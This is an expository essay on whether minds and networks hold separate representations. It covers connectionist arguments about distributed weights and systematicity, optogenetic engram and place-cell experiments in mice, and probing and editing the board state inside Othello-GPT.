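The first fact is that the input (1, 1) should give 1, and the second is that (1, −1) should give 0. So w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ = 0, and both weights must be 0.5.

Suppose the second fact changes, so that (1, −1) should also give 1. The weights become (1, 0). Both weights have changed, so neither holds the second fact by itself. But the change as a whole is (0.5, −0.5), which is half of the second input. It doesn't affect the first fact, because the output for (1, 1) gains 0.5 from one weight and loses 0.5 from the other.

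In this network each fact has its own ingredient. The new weights are half of the first input plus half of the second:

(1, 0) = 0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1)

When the input is (1, 1), the second ingredient contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the first supplies the whole output. So although both facts use both weights, the second fact has its own lasting state, which acts only when that fact's input arrives. The third premise rules out such a state.

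It works because the two inputs are at right angles, meaning that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives 0. If the second input is instead (1, 0), the same sum with (1, 1) gives 1, and the weights must be (0, 1) to produce the earlier targets of 1 and 0. If the second target then changes to 1, the simplest correction is to add the second input to the weights, which gives (1, 1). That fixes the second fact but raises the output for the first from 1 to 2, an effect called interference. In general, adding k times one input to the weights changes the output for another input by k times the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

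An editor can still change the second fact without damaging the first, because the weights (1, 0) satisfy both. But getting there from (0, 1) means adding (1, −1), which is not a multiple of the second input, so the editor has to know about the first fact to make this change.

Overlap also blurs the causes. Before the edit, the weights (0, 1) are the first input minus the second. When the second input arrives, the first ingredient contributes 1 and the second contributes −1, so the output of 0 depends on both. After the edit, the weights (1, 0) are simply the second input. Nothing remains of the first fact's ingredient, yet the network still gets the first fact right. (The same kind of overlap is presumably how Network A got "Cats have legs" right without training, since the sentence shares its code with things the network had learned about cats and about legs.)

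Network A's sixteen sentences all overlap. Every code begins with 11, so no two are at right angles. The sentence added for Network B overlaps with them too, and "Fish have eggs" shares three active inputs with "Dogs have fur". Each network's four-dimensional hidden layer can hold at most four patterns at right angles to one another. Large networks can hold far more, though they may also store more items than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Methods for editing single facts in language models use the same geometry as the two-weight example.

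### Patterns, dispositions and clusters

Ramsey and colleagues considered whether the network might store the facts separately, in a code that casual inspection would miss. They conceded that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to find one.

Ramsey and colleagues credit Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, among others, with the suggestion to look at the hidden units' activity instead of the weights. "Dogs have fur" produces the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12), a point in a four-dimensional activation space, and each sentence has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues reply that such a pattern lasts only while the sentence is at the input, and that the network can have only one pattern at a time. But people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even while thinking about something else.

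The belief might instead be the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues agree that such dispositions last, but argue that they can't be separated because the same weights underlie all of them. If a network has one disposition for sentences about the hotel and another for sentences about the train, they see no way to say that one helped produce a given conclusion and the other did not.

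The two-weight example shows that this answer is too general, since two dispositions there share all their weights and only one contributes at a time. Forster and Saidel make this objection in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*. They take the original argument to assume that if the weights encoding one representation are active, every other representation in those weights is active too, and they offer a concrete network as a counterexample. A defender can reply that whatever is causally separate in such a model isn't truly distributed. This reply has some force, because the two-weight network has one fact per direction, and a change of axes would give it one fact per weight. But if we accept it, "distributed" no longer means "spread over many weights", and we can't tell whether a network is distributed by looking at its weights one at a time, as Ramsey and colleagues did when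 they compared their networks.

To find structures larger than single points, researchers use cluster analysis. They record the hidden pattern for each input, measure the distances between patterns, and group the ones that lie close together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes such an analysis of NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce written English. NETtalk has no unit for vowels or for consonants, but vowels produce one characteristic pattern across all its hidden units and consonants produce another. Nicholas Shea has proposed that these clusters, and the relations between them, are what carry content in such networks.

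Clusters also help answer another part of Ramsey and colleagues' original argument. They claimed that believing that dogs have fur isn't a real psychological kind, because the countless possible networks that store "Dogs have fur" share nothing that a scientist could describe without mentioning dogs or fur. But Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell found that networks with different structures, trained on the same task, develop strongly similar arrangements of patterns. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore object that similarity is not enough. They argue that explaining what someone does requires a belief and a desire to be about the same thing, and a landscape with a tiger may be very similar to one without.

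It's also not clear that clusters would correspond to individual beliefs. The clusters in NETtalk correspond to categories like "vowel", and those in Network A might only separate true sentences from false ones, which would not identify the belief that dogs have fur.

### Are the patterns causes?

Another objection is that the clusters are found by the analyst and may play no role in how the network operates. Each unit multiplies, adds and passes on a number, whether or not anyone has grouped the points into clusters. William Ramsey argued in 1997 that representations attributed to networks in this way do not help explain what the networks do, though Daniel Haybron disputed this.

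The objection is right about clusters that nobody has tested. A probe could read the artificial frog's light direction perfectly, yet that direction had no effect on the jaws. But an intervention can show whether a pattern is a cause. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) describes a 2019 experiment on a network that translated "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" into French. When the experimenters altered the activity of one unit at the word "supported", the French verb changed from past to present and the rest of the sentence stayed the same. This is good evidence of a separate, causally active item. However, the item is grammatical, and Boleda thinks grammar is more discrete than word meaning, so it doesn't follow that networks store facts in the same way.

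Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. I dial the emergency number because I believe there has been a crash, and I would have dialled it whatever I believed about cats. Stich replies that this test fails when another belief could have led to the same result. Suppose Clouseau used the belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly imply that the train belief played no role. An experimenter could avoid this problem by suppressing the hotel belief and then removing the train belief, but only if the two are separate enough to suppress one at a time. So Clark's test can't replace the search for separate states, at least in cases like this one.

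Errors are also harder to locate. If Network A gave a high output for "Fish have fleas", the output would be wrong by the standard of its training. But the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky observed that in such systems, one can't always trace a failure like that to a particular inner state. The network as a whole would have the facts wrong, without any single state misrepresenting them.

### John loves Mary

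Another argument from the same period holds that thought must use separate, reusable parts because human abilities come in groups. An English speaker who can understand "John loves Mary", for example, can also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this grouping systematicity in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988).

Sentence-like representations explain this easily. If the thought that John loves Mary contains symbols for John, loving and Mary, anyone who can have it already has the parts of the thought that Mary loves John and a way of putting them together. Networks, however, can learn to recognise one sentence without the other. *Systematicity redux* sets out Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge as a dilemma: either networks can't explain systematicity and are inadequate as a theory of the mind, or they explain it by implementing a language of thought and are no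 alternative to one.

Smolensky looked for a middle position between the two. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he held that thinking satisfies soft constraints instead of following hard rules, and that symbolic and network descriptions both help to explain it. He also invented a way to build structured patterns without storing the parts side by side. It assigns a pattern to each name and each role, multiplies every entry of a name's pattern by every entry of its role's pattern, and adds the resulting grids of products together, entry by entry.

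For example, let John be (1, 1) and Mary (1, −1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved one be (1, −1). John as lover gives the four numbers (1, 1, 1, 1), and Mary as loved one gives (1, −1, −1, 1). Adding them gives the pattern for "John loves Mary", which is (2, 0, 0, 2). The same steps give (2, 0, 0, −2) for "Mary loves John". The two patterns differ only in the fourth number, which doesn't stand for either John or Mary.

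We can recover the lover's name from the first sentence by splitting the four numbers into two pairs, (2, 0) and (0, 2), multiplying each pair by the lover role entry by entry, and adding. This gives (2, 2), and halving it gives (1, 1), which is John. The same steps on the second sentence give Mary. Recovery is exact because the two roles are at right angles. If they overlapped, the answer would include part of the loved one's numbers, just as one fact interfered with another in the two-weight network.

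A written sentence contains its words, whereas (2, 0, 0, 2) only allows someone to calculate its parts, such as John's pattern. Information about those parts can still affect the result, even though no separate state holds them. David Chalmers showed in 1990 that networks can process patterns like these correctly without first extracting the parts. This answers the objection that John's pattern isn't really present in (2, 0, 0, 2) and so can't cause anything.

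Smolensky also thought that the parts could vary with context. In his example, a network represents several scenes that involve coffee, and the pattern for coffee is slightly different in each. Fodor and Lepore object that the meaning of a whole can depend on its parts in a regular way only if the parts keep the same meaning in different wholes, as "brown" does in "brown dog" and "brown cat". This is a real difficulty if the differences are large, but small differences may leave enough regularity for human thinkers, who are only roughly systematic.

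Fodor and Brian McLaughlin gave a different reply. They argued that networks can be systematic, but only by luck, because nothing in their design guarantees it. Several critics pointed out that symbolic programs don't guarantee it either, since one can easily write a program with rules for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John". To guarantee systematicity, both kinds of system need further assumptions about how they process what they represent, and in a network these would most obviously come from what it learns.

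Early results were mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that networks trained in 2018 on a small language of commands could carry out "jump around right" without having been trained on that phrase, but did very badly on commands longer than those in training. Today's language models handle new sentences far better, and researchers can examine how they do it.

Boleda describes a study of how GPT-2 small, an early language model, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some components detect that John's name has occurred twice. Others stop the model from copying the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name, Mary. The procedure doesn't depend on which names appear, so the model has something close to the reusable parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, though nobody designed it to have them. But both names are in the text for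 the model to copy. Clouseau's belief about the hotel has to last for months while he thinks about other things, and a circuit for copying names doesn't show what form a lasting memory takes.

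## Memory traces and place cells in rodents

If a mouse remembers for weeks that a room is dangerous, there must be a lasting change in its brain, which neuroscientists call an engram. They can now mark many of the cells that were active while a mouse formed a memory, use light to make those cells fire later, and see what the mouse does. These experiments are the strongest evidence that brains contain representations that a researcher can find and manipulate. They also test whether the animal uses the representation, which the frog recordings did not.

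Most of this work is on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that mammals need to remember places and events. In one of its regions, the dentate gyrus, an unusually small share of the main cells, only 2–4%, become active in any given place. Mostly the same cells become active whenever the animal returns there, and a different set becomes active somewhere else.

### Tagging cells while a mouse learns

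Liu, Ramirez and colleagues, in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall* (2012), used c-fos, a gene that neurons switch on shortly after a burst of activity. In their mice, c-fos also starts production of the protein tTA. They injected the dentate gyrus with a virus carrying the gene for channelrhodopsin-2, which makes a neuron fire when blue light reaches it. tTA switches this gene on unless the mice are fed the drug doxycycline.

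The drug therefore lets the experimenters choose when cells are tagged. While the mice eat it, even active cells do not make the light-sensitive protein. When the experimenters take the drug away for a day or two, cells that become active start to make the protein, and putting the drug back ends the tagging. An optical fibre can later shine light on the whole area, but only the tagged cells will respond to it.

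The tag marks cells that were active during a certain period, whatever activated them. The two days without the drug lasted much longer than the training, so some of the tagged cells had been responding to ordinary events in the home cage.

### A fear memory in a harmless room

The mice first spent five days getting used to a neutral room, with the light on for half of each session. Mice freeze when frightened, but these rarely did. The team then took them off the drug and, in a different room, gave them foot shocks, each at the end of a tone. The mice then went back on the drug and returned to the neutral room for five days of tests, which alternated three minutes with the light off and three minutes with it on.

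| Group | What the tagged cells had been active for | Freezing in the neutral room with the light on |
|---|---|---|
| Main group | Shocks in another room | About 15% |
| One day off the drug instead of two | Shocks in another room | About 25% |
| Tagging and light on both sides of the brain | Shocks in another room | About 35% |
| No shock | The same room and tone, without shocks | No increase |
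| Inert tag | Shocks in another room, but the tag does not respond to light | No increase |
| Wrong room tagged | A harmless third room; the shocks came while tagging was off | No significant increase |

The first five groups had between 5 and 12 mice each. Liu and colleagues describe their best result, 35% freezing, as almost as high as the freezing produced by the room where mice had received shocks. In earlier work, however, mice returned to such a room typically froze about 60% of the time. A later study of diet and memory, *Dietary polyphenols enhance optogenetic recall of fear memory in hippocampal dentate gyrus*, reproduced the basic effect.

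The group with the inert tag shows that the light alone doesn't frighten the mice, and the unshocked group shows that activating a similar number of dentate cells doesn't either. The last group is the most informative because those mice had a fear memory, yet they did not freeze when the light reactivated cells tagged in a different room. The effect therefore depends on which cells fire, not only on whether the mouse has learned to fear something.

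It is less clear what the mice remembered, because the experiment measured only freezing. *Light activates ingrained fear memories*, a trade-press report, quotes Xu Liu as saying that by reactivating these cells "an entire memory can be recalled". But a mouse may freeze because it recalls the shock room in some detail, or because it is suddenly afraid without recalling anything. This is another version of the disjunction problem, since the tagged cells in the main group had been active for the room and the danger together.

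### A false memory

Ramirez's *Implanting false memories* describes a second experiment from the same laboratory. The team tagged dentate cells while mice explored a harmless room. The next day, the mice received shocks in a second room while light reactivated the tagged cells. The mice later froze when they returned to the first room, where they had never been shocked, but not in an unfamiliar third room.

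The first test compared 8 mice whose tag responded to light with 6 whose tag did not. A larger test compared 11 mice that had the working tag and got light during the shocks with 12 that had the inert tag and 9 that had the working tag but got no light during the shocks. Again, only the mice with both the working tag and the light developed the fear. When the team tagged cells in the third room instead of the first, the mice came to fear the third room. In another test, 8 mice learned to avoid one of two connected chambers, although they had not been shocked in either.

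These results are better evidence about content than the earlier ones. The cells had nothing to do with fear when the team tagged them. During the shocks, the mice could not see or smell the first room, yet they learned to fear it. The activity of the tagged cells must have stood in for the absent room, which is the kind of job that Clark and Toribio thought would need a representation. One can also correctly describe the same events as a chain of causes, in which a set of cells fires together with a shock and later triggers fear when the room makes it fire again. The two descriptions are compatible, because the causal one explains how the cells come to stand in for the room.

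The false memory wasn't independent of the real one. Mice that had received light during the shocks froze less in the room where the shocks happened than mice that hadn't received it. The team suggests that the two rooms competed for the association with the shock, as a bell and a lamp do when both come just before food.

The procedure failed in CA1, another region of the hippocampus. Ramirez and his team had found that the sets of active cells for two different rooms overlapped by about 1% in the dentate gyrus but by 30% in CA1, and they suggested that CA1 relies more on the timing of activity than on which cells are active. The failure may also partly reflect the choice of pulse rate. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed across multiple brain regions* reports later findings that tagged CA1 cells respond better to 4 pulses of light a second than to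 the 20 that work in the dentate gyrus.

### Place cells that steer behaviour

Some hippocampal neurons, called place cells, fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, the cell's place field. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) selected CA1 cells by their place fields rather than by when they had been active. This is a more specific test because cells tagged in the fear experiments seem mostly to signal which surroundings the animal is in, not where it is within them.

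Each mouse had its head held still and ran on a wheel through a virtual corridor 2 metres long. To earn sugar water, it had to stop in a reward zone that began 160 cm along, stay there for three seconds and lick at least three times. If it licked more than ten times elsewhere, the trial ended. The team watched about 600 neurons at once through a microscope, using a protein that glows when a cell is active, and found place fields in about 140 of them. They then used a second laser to make chosen cells fire over the course of one second whenever the mouse passed the 105 cm mark.

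When the researchers stimulated cells whose fields lay in the reward zone, the mice licked more at the stimulation point, well short of the zone (p = 0.0098, from 12 sessions with 8 mice). On average, only about 15 of the reward-zone cells responded to the laser. Licking rose more in sessions where more of them responded, although that number accounted for only about a third of the variation (R² = 0.34). Licking did not increase when the researchers stimulated start-zone cells, cells without place fields, or no cells at all. More of the cells without place fields responded than reward-zone cells, so a general increase in activity can't explain the extra licking.

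Stimulating start-zone cells at the same point made the mice run straight past the reward zone more often than stimulating reward-zone cells did. Robinson and colleagues suggest that some mice were tracking their position partly by adding up their own movements, and that the stimulation set this running estimate back.

Together, the two results are hard to explain without mentioning what the cells stand for. The mouse was at the same point in the corridor each time, and similar numbers of cells responded. One set made it behave as if it had already arrived, and the other as if it had further to go. Yetman asked for interventions that change behaviour in a way that makes sense given the supposed content, and this is a clear example. The mouse also made mistakes by a standard that mattered to it, since licking too early could make it miss the sugar water.

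The laser probably also activated a few cells above or below the ones in view, and the team estimates that one or two of the reward-zone cells in a typical session may have signalled reward rather than location. But the stimulation usually produced less activity than the cells showed when the mouse ran through their place fields, so the behaviour is unlikely to have come from forcing them into an abnormal state.

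### Do neuroscientists observe representations?

In *Neural Representations Observed*, Thomson and Piccinini (2018) argue that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory, and that representations are therefore as real as neurons or the electrical pulses that neurons produce. Philosophers have mostly treated representations as things that a theory posits to explain behaviour, and have debated whether the explanations are good enough to justify them. Thomson and Piccinini think this debate starts from a mistake. In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, Piccinini adds that neuroscientists posited representations in the nineteenth century without observing them, but have since developed the techniques to confirm that they exist.

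Thomson and Piccinini do not discuss the representation of space in their paper, but Robinson's experiment fits their argument well. A microscope shows that a cell lights up, but not what its activity represents. The team inferred this by recording where in the corridor each cell fired and then making it fire somewhere else. A sceptic can fairly say that this supports a theory about representations but is not a direct observation of one. However, many ordinary scientific observations also depend on inference. A doctor who observes that a heart valve is leaking, for example, relies on knowing what the valve is for.

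In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin accepts that representations should be observable if they are working parts of the brain, but argues that nobody has observed a structural representation, the kind that works like a map. He thinks neuroscience needs this kind because a map's shape both gives it its content and affects what its user does. His conditions are much the same as Lee and Calder's, which the governor's arms didn't meet, except that he requires all of them. The representation's resemblance to its target must guide action. Each part of the representation must also correspond to one part of the target, and a single relation between its parts must mirror a single relation between the target's parts.

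A single neuron's response has no obvious parts that stand for parts of anything, so Facchin suggests that it is better described as an indicator, a signal that something is present. Many brain areas contain sheets of cells laid out like the body or the visual field, but he argues that the layout has no effect on behaviour. He describes an experiment in which Hartmann and colleagues (2016) gave rats infrared sensors connected to the part of the brain that handles touch. The rats learned to use the sensors whether or not the connections matched the layout of the body, although they learned faster when the connections matched.

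Facchin concedes that this argument may not apply to the hippocampus, where the proposed map depends on which cells tend to activate which, not on where the cells are. If one place cell tends to activate another, their places are usually close together. Changing those connections would change what the animal does. His objection to the hippocampal map is that place cells also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events, so they don't correspond one-to-one with places. A road map is still a map if one dot stands for both Paris and Rome, but he doubts that it would be if every dot stood for several cities.

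Both sides can accept everything that Robinson's team recorded, but they disagree about what a representation has to be. Facchin's argument requires each part of a structural representation to stand for exactly one part of the target, and he notes that Thomson and Piccinini's account isn't centred on structural representations. If a representation only has to carry information that the animal uses, the reward-zone cells qualify, even if they respond to other things in other settings.

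The one-to-one requirement seems too strict, even for something like a map. In the artificial frog, neither unit alone showed whether there was a fly, but the two together did. Brain areas that receive signals from many place cells could similarly extract a location from the combined pattern. But that pattern might just be a more reliable indicator than any single cell, so this doesn't establish that the hippocampus contains a map.

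To show that the map-like structure itself guides behaviour, an experimenter would have to distort the structure and see whether navigation worsens accordingly. Robinson's experiment came close to this by accident. After the team stimulated place cells, many place fields shifted towards the middle of the corridor, including those of cells the laser hadn't targeted. The further the fields as a whole shifted away from the reward zone, the less the mice licked there. But the relationship was weak (R² = 0.12, across 41 sessions), and the shift might not have caused the drop in licking.

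### Cells that change their tuning

Robinson's team recorded and stimulated each set of cells on the same day. A month later, many of the cells might no longer have responded to the reward zone, a gradual change that neuroscientists call representational drift.

In *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes* (2013), Ziv and colleagues followed thousands of CA1 cells for weeks while mice repeatedly explored a familiar place. The set of cells with place fields changed from day to day, with only about 15–25% overlap between any two days, but the cells that reappeared kept the same fields. If the overlap were the same in Robinson's corridor, only two to four of 15 reward-zone cells would still be reward-zone cells on a given later day.

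Drift also occurs outside the hippocampus. In *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex* (2017), Driscoll and colleagues recorded neurons in mice for a month as the mice performed a virtual navigation task they had already mastered. Their performance was stable, but the cells that carried information about the task changed considerably. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2021), Schoonover and colleagues trained a simple classifier, in effect a probe, to identify smells from the activity of cells in a mouse's brain. After 32 days, the same classifier did little better than chance.

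Climer and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments*, tested whether drift comes from small changes in the animals' surroundings or behaviour that experimenters had missed. They used virtual reality to tightly control what mice saw and smelled. The place cells still drifted, and differences in sensory input or behaviour had no detectable effect on how fast. This makes it much harder to attribute drift to unnoticed differences between sessions. Cells that were more excitable drifted less.

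A common reply is that the representation belongs to the whole population, which keeps its structure as individual cells join and drop out. There is good evidence for this in some brain areas. Driscoll's team found that the population's statistical properties were similar each day and that its information stayed stable for more than a week. But whether preserved structure is enough to explain stable behaviour depends on how other parts of the brain decode it.

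Suppose two cells excite a third, which makes the mouse start licking. On the first day only cell 1 fires in the reward zone, and a month later only cell 2 does. Both cells have changed completely, but the third receives the same total input, so the mouse still licks in the right place.

Suppose cell 1 fires in the reward zone, cell 2 fires in the start zone, and the mouse licks when cell 1 is more active than cell 2. A month later, the two cells have swapped zones. The activity patterns for the two zones differ as much as before, so a scientist could still train a new probe to tell them apart. But unless the licking circuit has changed too, the mouse will now lick in the start zone.

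Ziv's results are closer to the harmless case, since a circuit could rely on the minority of cells that reappear with the same fields. Schoonover's are closer to the second, because a circuit that read those cells in a fixed way would have failed, at least if it worked like the classifier. Either the circuits that use the smell signals keep adjusting as the signals change, or the mouse recognises familiar smells using some other brain area.

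The reply also leads back to Facchin's argument. The structure that persists is a set of relations among patterns that occur at different times, and he denies that such a set can be a physical part of the brain, because the patterns never exist together. Even if he is right, the mouse may still represent the reward zone on every visit. In that case, the content can outlast any particular vehicle, and a list of the cells that stand for the reward zone may be accurate today and mostly out of date in a month.

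Some tagged cells still keep their effect for a long time. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* describes mice that received shocks when they were 17 days old and had forgotten the experience by adulthood. When the experimenters used light to reactivate the tagged dentate cells at 63 days, these mice froze, while mice that had been in the same room without shocks did not. So the trace can survive even when the animal can't use it. But the light forces the cells to fire, so a result like this can't show whether ordinary recall would still use them.

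### How separate are the memories?

In the dentate gyrus, different memories involve largely different cells. Liu and colleagues found that the sets of cells for two rooms overlapped only as much as expected by chance. If each room activates 3% of the cells, at most 33 rooms can have completely separate sets. If the sets are random and a mouse knows 100 rooms, the average cell would belong to three sets, and reactivating one room's cells would also reactivate about 3% of the cells for every other room. This is probably too few to bring back a second memory, which would explain why reactivating the wrong room's cells didn't make the mice freeze. In CA1, where the overlap between two rooms was 30%, it is much less obvious that one could reactivate a single memory by itself.

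The tagged cells are also only part of a memory. Liu's team thinks that the dentate cells supply the memory of the room, while the link between the room and the shock depends on the amygdala, a region involved in fear. On this view, the light triggers fear through other cells that the experimenters did not manipulate directly. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* describes the same possible route.

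*Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a review, cites an experiment in which Denny and colleagues silenced tagged dentate cells during recall. The mice showed less fear, so the cells contribute to normal remembering. But Liu's team points out that other parts of the hippocampus may form their own traces of the same room and may be able to reach the amygdala without the dentate gyrus. Deleting one set of cells might therefore weaken a memory without erasing it.

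Stimulation can also disturb cells outside the chosen set. In Robinson's experiment, activating place cells suppressed other place cells more than usual, though activating a larger number of cells without place fields did not. After sessions in which the experimenters stimulated reward-zone cells, the mice licked less in the actual reward zone, even though the laser was off. The stimulation had altered the system that keeps track of places, as well as where the mouse seemed to think it was.

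The number of cells an experimenter tags partly determines how separate two memories appear. Ramirez contrasts his team's false-memory experiment with an earlier study that tagged active cells throughout the forebrain and reactivated them with a drug over a longer period. Mice in the earlier study showed more fear when the experimenters reactivated the first room's cells while the mice were in the second room, but not in either room alone, as though the two rooms had merged into one memory.

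Separation can also decline as a memory ages. The dentate gyrus keeps producing new neurons in adult mice. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* reports that, in experiments by Golbabaei and colleagues, these neurons gradually made existing memory traces less specific, so that the animals came to treat similar places alike. Ko and colleagues found that preventing new neurons from forming kept memories precise, while encouraging their formation made memories general sooner.

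## Othello-GPT: a board state inside a move predictor

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether language models only memorise which words tend to follow which, or also build an internal picture of whatever produces the text. They trained a network, Othello-GPT, to continue games of Othello from lists of moves alone. They then looked for representations inside the network and manipulated them, as Robinson's team had done with place cells. Much of the later debate about "world models" in such networks starts from their results.

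### A network that never sees the board

Othello is played on an 8 by 8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. The players take turns to place a disc, and each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs change colour, so a square can switch between black and white many times in one game.

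Othello-GPT is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with eight layers. Its vocabulary has 60 "words", one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Its input doesn't explicitly include the board, the two colours or the fact that C4 is next to C5. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. On held-out games, the first copy's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

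Memorising games can't explain this. The team trained another copy of the model without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, but still only 0.02% of the model's predictions were illegal.

The team then trained probes to report whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only multiply activities by fixed weights and add them up, did poorly. A non-linear probe, with a small hidden layer of its own, did much better. These are the error rates in whichever layer gave the best result:

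| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is the control. Its weights are random, but its activations still contain information about the moves, so a probe can always recover some of the board state. But the non-linear probe barely improved on the linear one in this network, so most of its success with the trained networks must come from what they learned.

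To find out whether the network uses this information, the team changed it. They picked a square in an unfinished game and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to a different state for that square. They did this in five successive layers and let the network predict the next move. If the altered board allowed eight legal moves, they compared those with the network's top eight predictions, counting each legal move it missed and each illegal one it included. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors. Without the edit, predictions averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the same altered boards. In another 1,000 cases, legal play could never produce the altered board, so the network can't have learned from any game which moves should follow it. The average there was 0.06 errors, against 2.59 without the edit.

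These results are good evidence that the network uses its information about the board, and that the squares are separable. Each edit changed one square, and the predictions fitted a board with the other 63 unchanged. The network could also be wrong in a clear sense, because after an edit it predicted moves that were illegal in the actual game. But the network does not store any square's state in just one place. In one game that Li and colleagues illustrate, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and the change held only after they repeated it in later layers.

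### Black and white, or mine and yours?

Because linear probes had failed, Li's team concluded that the board representation was fundamentally non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained to predict the wrong property, the colour of each disc. The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, whatever their colour. When Nanda's team trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from that player's point of view, the best accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%.

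An example shows how changing the labels can make so much difference. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then m·t, with black as +1 and white as −1.

| Player about to move | Owner of the disc | t | m | Colour, m·t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
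| Black | Yours | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Mine | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Yours | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose a layer contains m and t and nothing else about the disc. A linear probe calculates a·m + b·t + k, where a, b and k are fixed numbers, and outputs "black" if the total is positive. To classify the two black rows correctly, a + b + k and −a − b + k must both be positive, so their sum, 2k, must be positive. To classify the two white rows correctly, −a + b + k and a − b + k must both be negative, so 2k must be negative. No k meets both conditions, so no linear probe can read the colour from this layer, although one can read ownership from m alone.

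A non-linear probe can compute a disc's colour from ownership (m) and turn (t) with two hidden units. One outputs m + t when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same with −m − t. Their sum is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one, so Li's non-linear probe could have computed the colours itself.

This also fits the 75% that linear probes scored on black and white. About half the squares are empty at an average point in a game, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 75% of the time. (The network had 512 numbers per layer and could have given colour a direction of its own, but the poor score suggests that it didn't.)

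Nanda and colleagues then used their probes to edit the board state inside the network. They could switch a disc's owner by adding one fixed direction to the activations in each layer, without the step-by-step adjustment that Li's team had needed. After these edits, the network's predictions had an average of 0.10 errors. When they "erased" a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the average was 0.02. Attention heads bring in information from earlier moves, and the team found some that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. This suggests that the network itself uses the distinction between "mine" and "yours" that the probes can read.

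The network also carries information about each disc's colour, but these experiments don't show that it uses this information. Li's edits can't settle the question, because changing a disc's colour also changes its owner if the turn stays the same. An experimenter might separate the two by changing only the network's signal for whose turn it is, if it has one. The network should then keep predicting the same moves if it relies on ownership, but switch to the other player's moves if it relies on colour.

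More generally, a probe may fail because of the variables the researcher chose to look for. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher looking for distance would call the representation non-linear, but gravitational force depends on the square, so the square may be the more natural quantity for the network to represent.

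One response is to let a method propose the items before anyone labels them. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* uses a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. The paper reports items in Othello-GPT related to a disc's colour and to how secure the disc is, although nobody had trained a probe to look for security. The method still depends partly on the researcher's vocabulary, because a person has to decide what each item stands for.

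### One board or many local rules?

A person keeping track of a game follows one general procedure. Starting from the new disc, they look along each of the eight directions, pass over the opponent's discs until they reach one of the player's own, and flip the discs in between. Some researchers who have tried to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT think it relies on a large collection of local rules instead. One rule might be that if the last move was A4, the opponent had B4 and the player who moved had C4, then B4 is flipped. Enough such rules would give the right answer in nearly every game.

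This reading fits all the results of the editing experiments. The state of each square could be represented explicitly even if the rules of Othello were only tacit in the weights, like the rules of arithmetic in the pocket calculator. The network also couldn't update the board one move at a time, as a person would. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take about as many layers as there are moves in a game, and Othello-GPT has only eight.

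Some of the evidence favours local rules. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) confirms that labelling discs "mine" and "yours" works well, with probe accuracy rising from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last few. It also reports that linear probes succeed even on a network with only one layer, which has very little capacity to work through a game. A natural explanation is that a disc often still belongs to whoever placed it, so a record of who played where already gives most of the board.

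Nanda's team compared the first layer at which the network got all 64 squares right with the first at which it got all the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game onwards, the network often got the moves right in an earlier layer than the board, even when the team counted only the squares that mattered for those moves. This is harder to reconcile with a single board that guides every move. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may not need the board to predict them. But editing the board still changed the predictions in those positions, with an average of 0.11 errors against 1.99 without the edit. The team's explanation is that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, only one of which uses the board.

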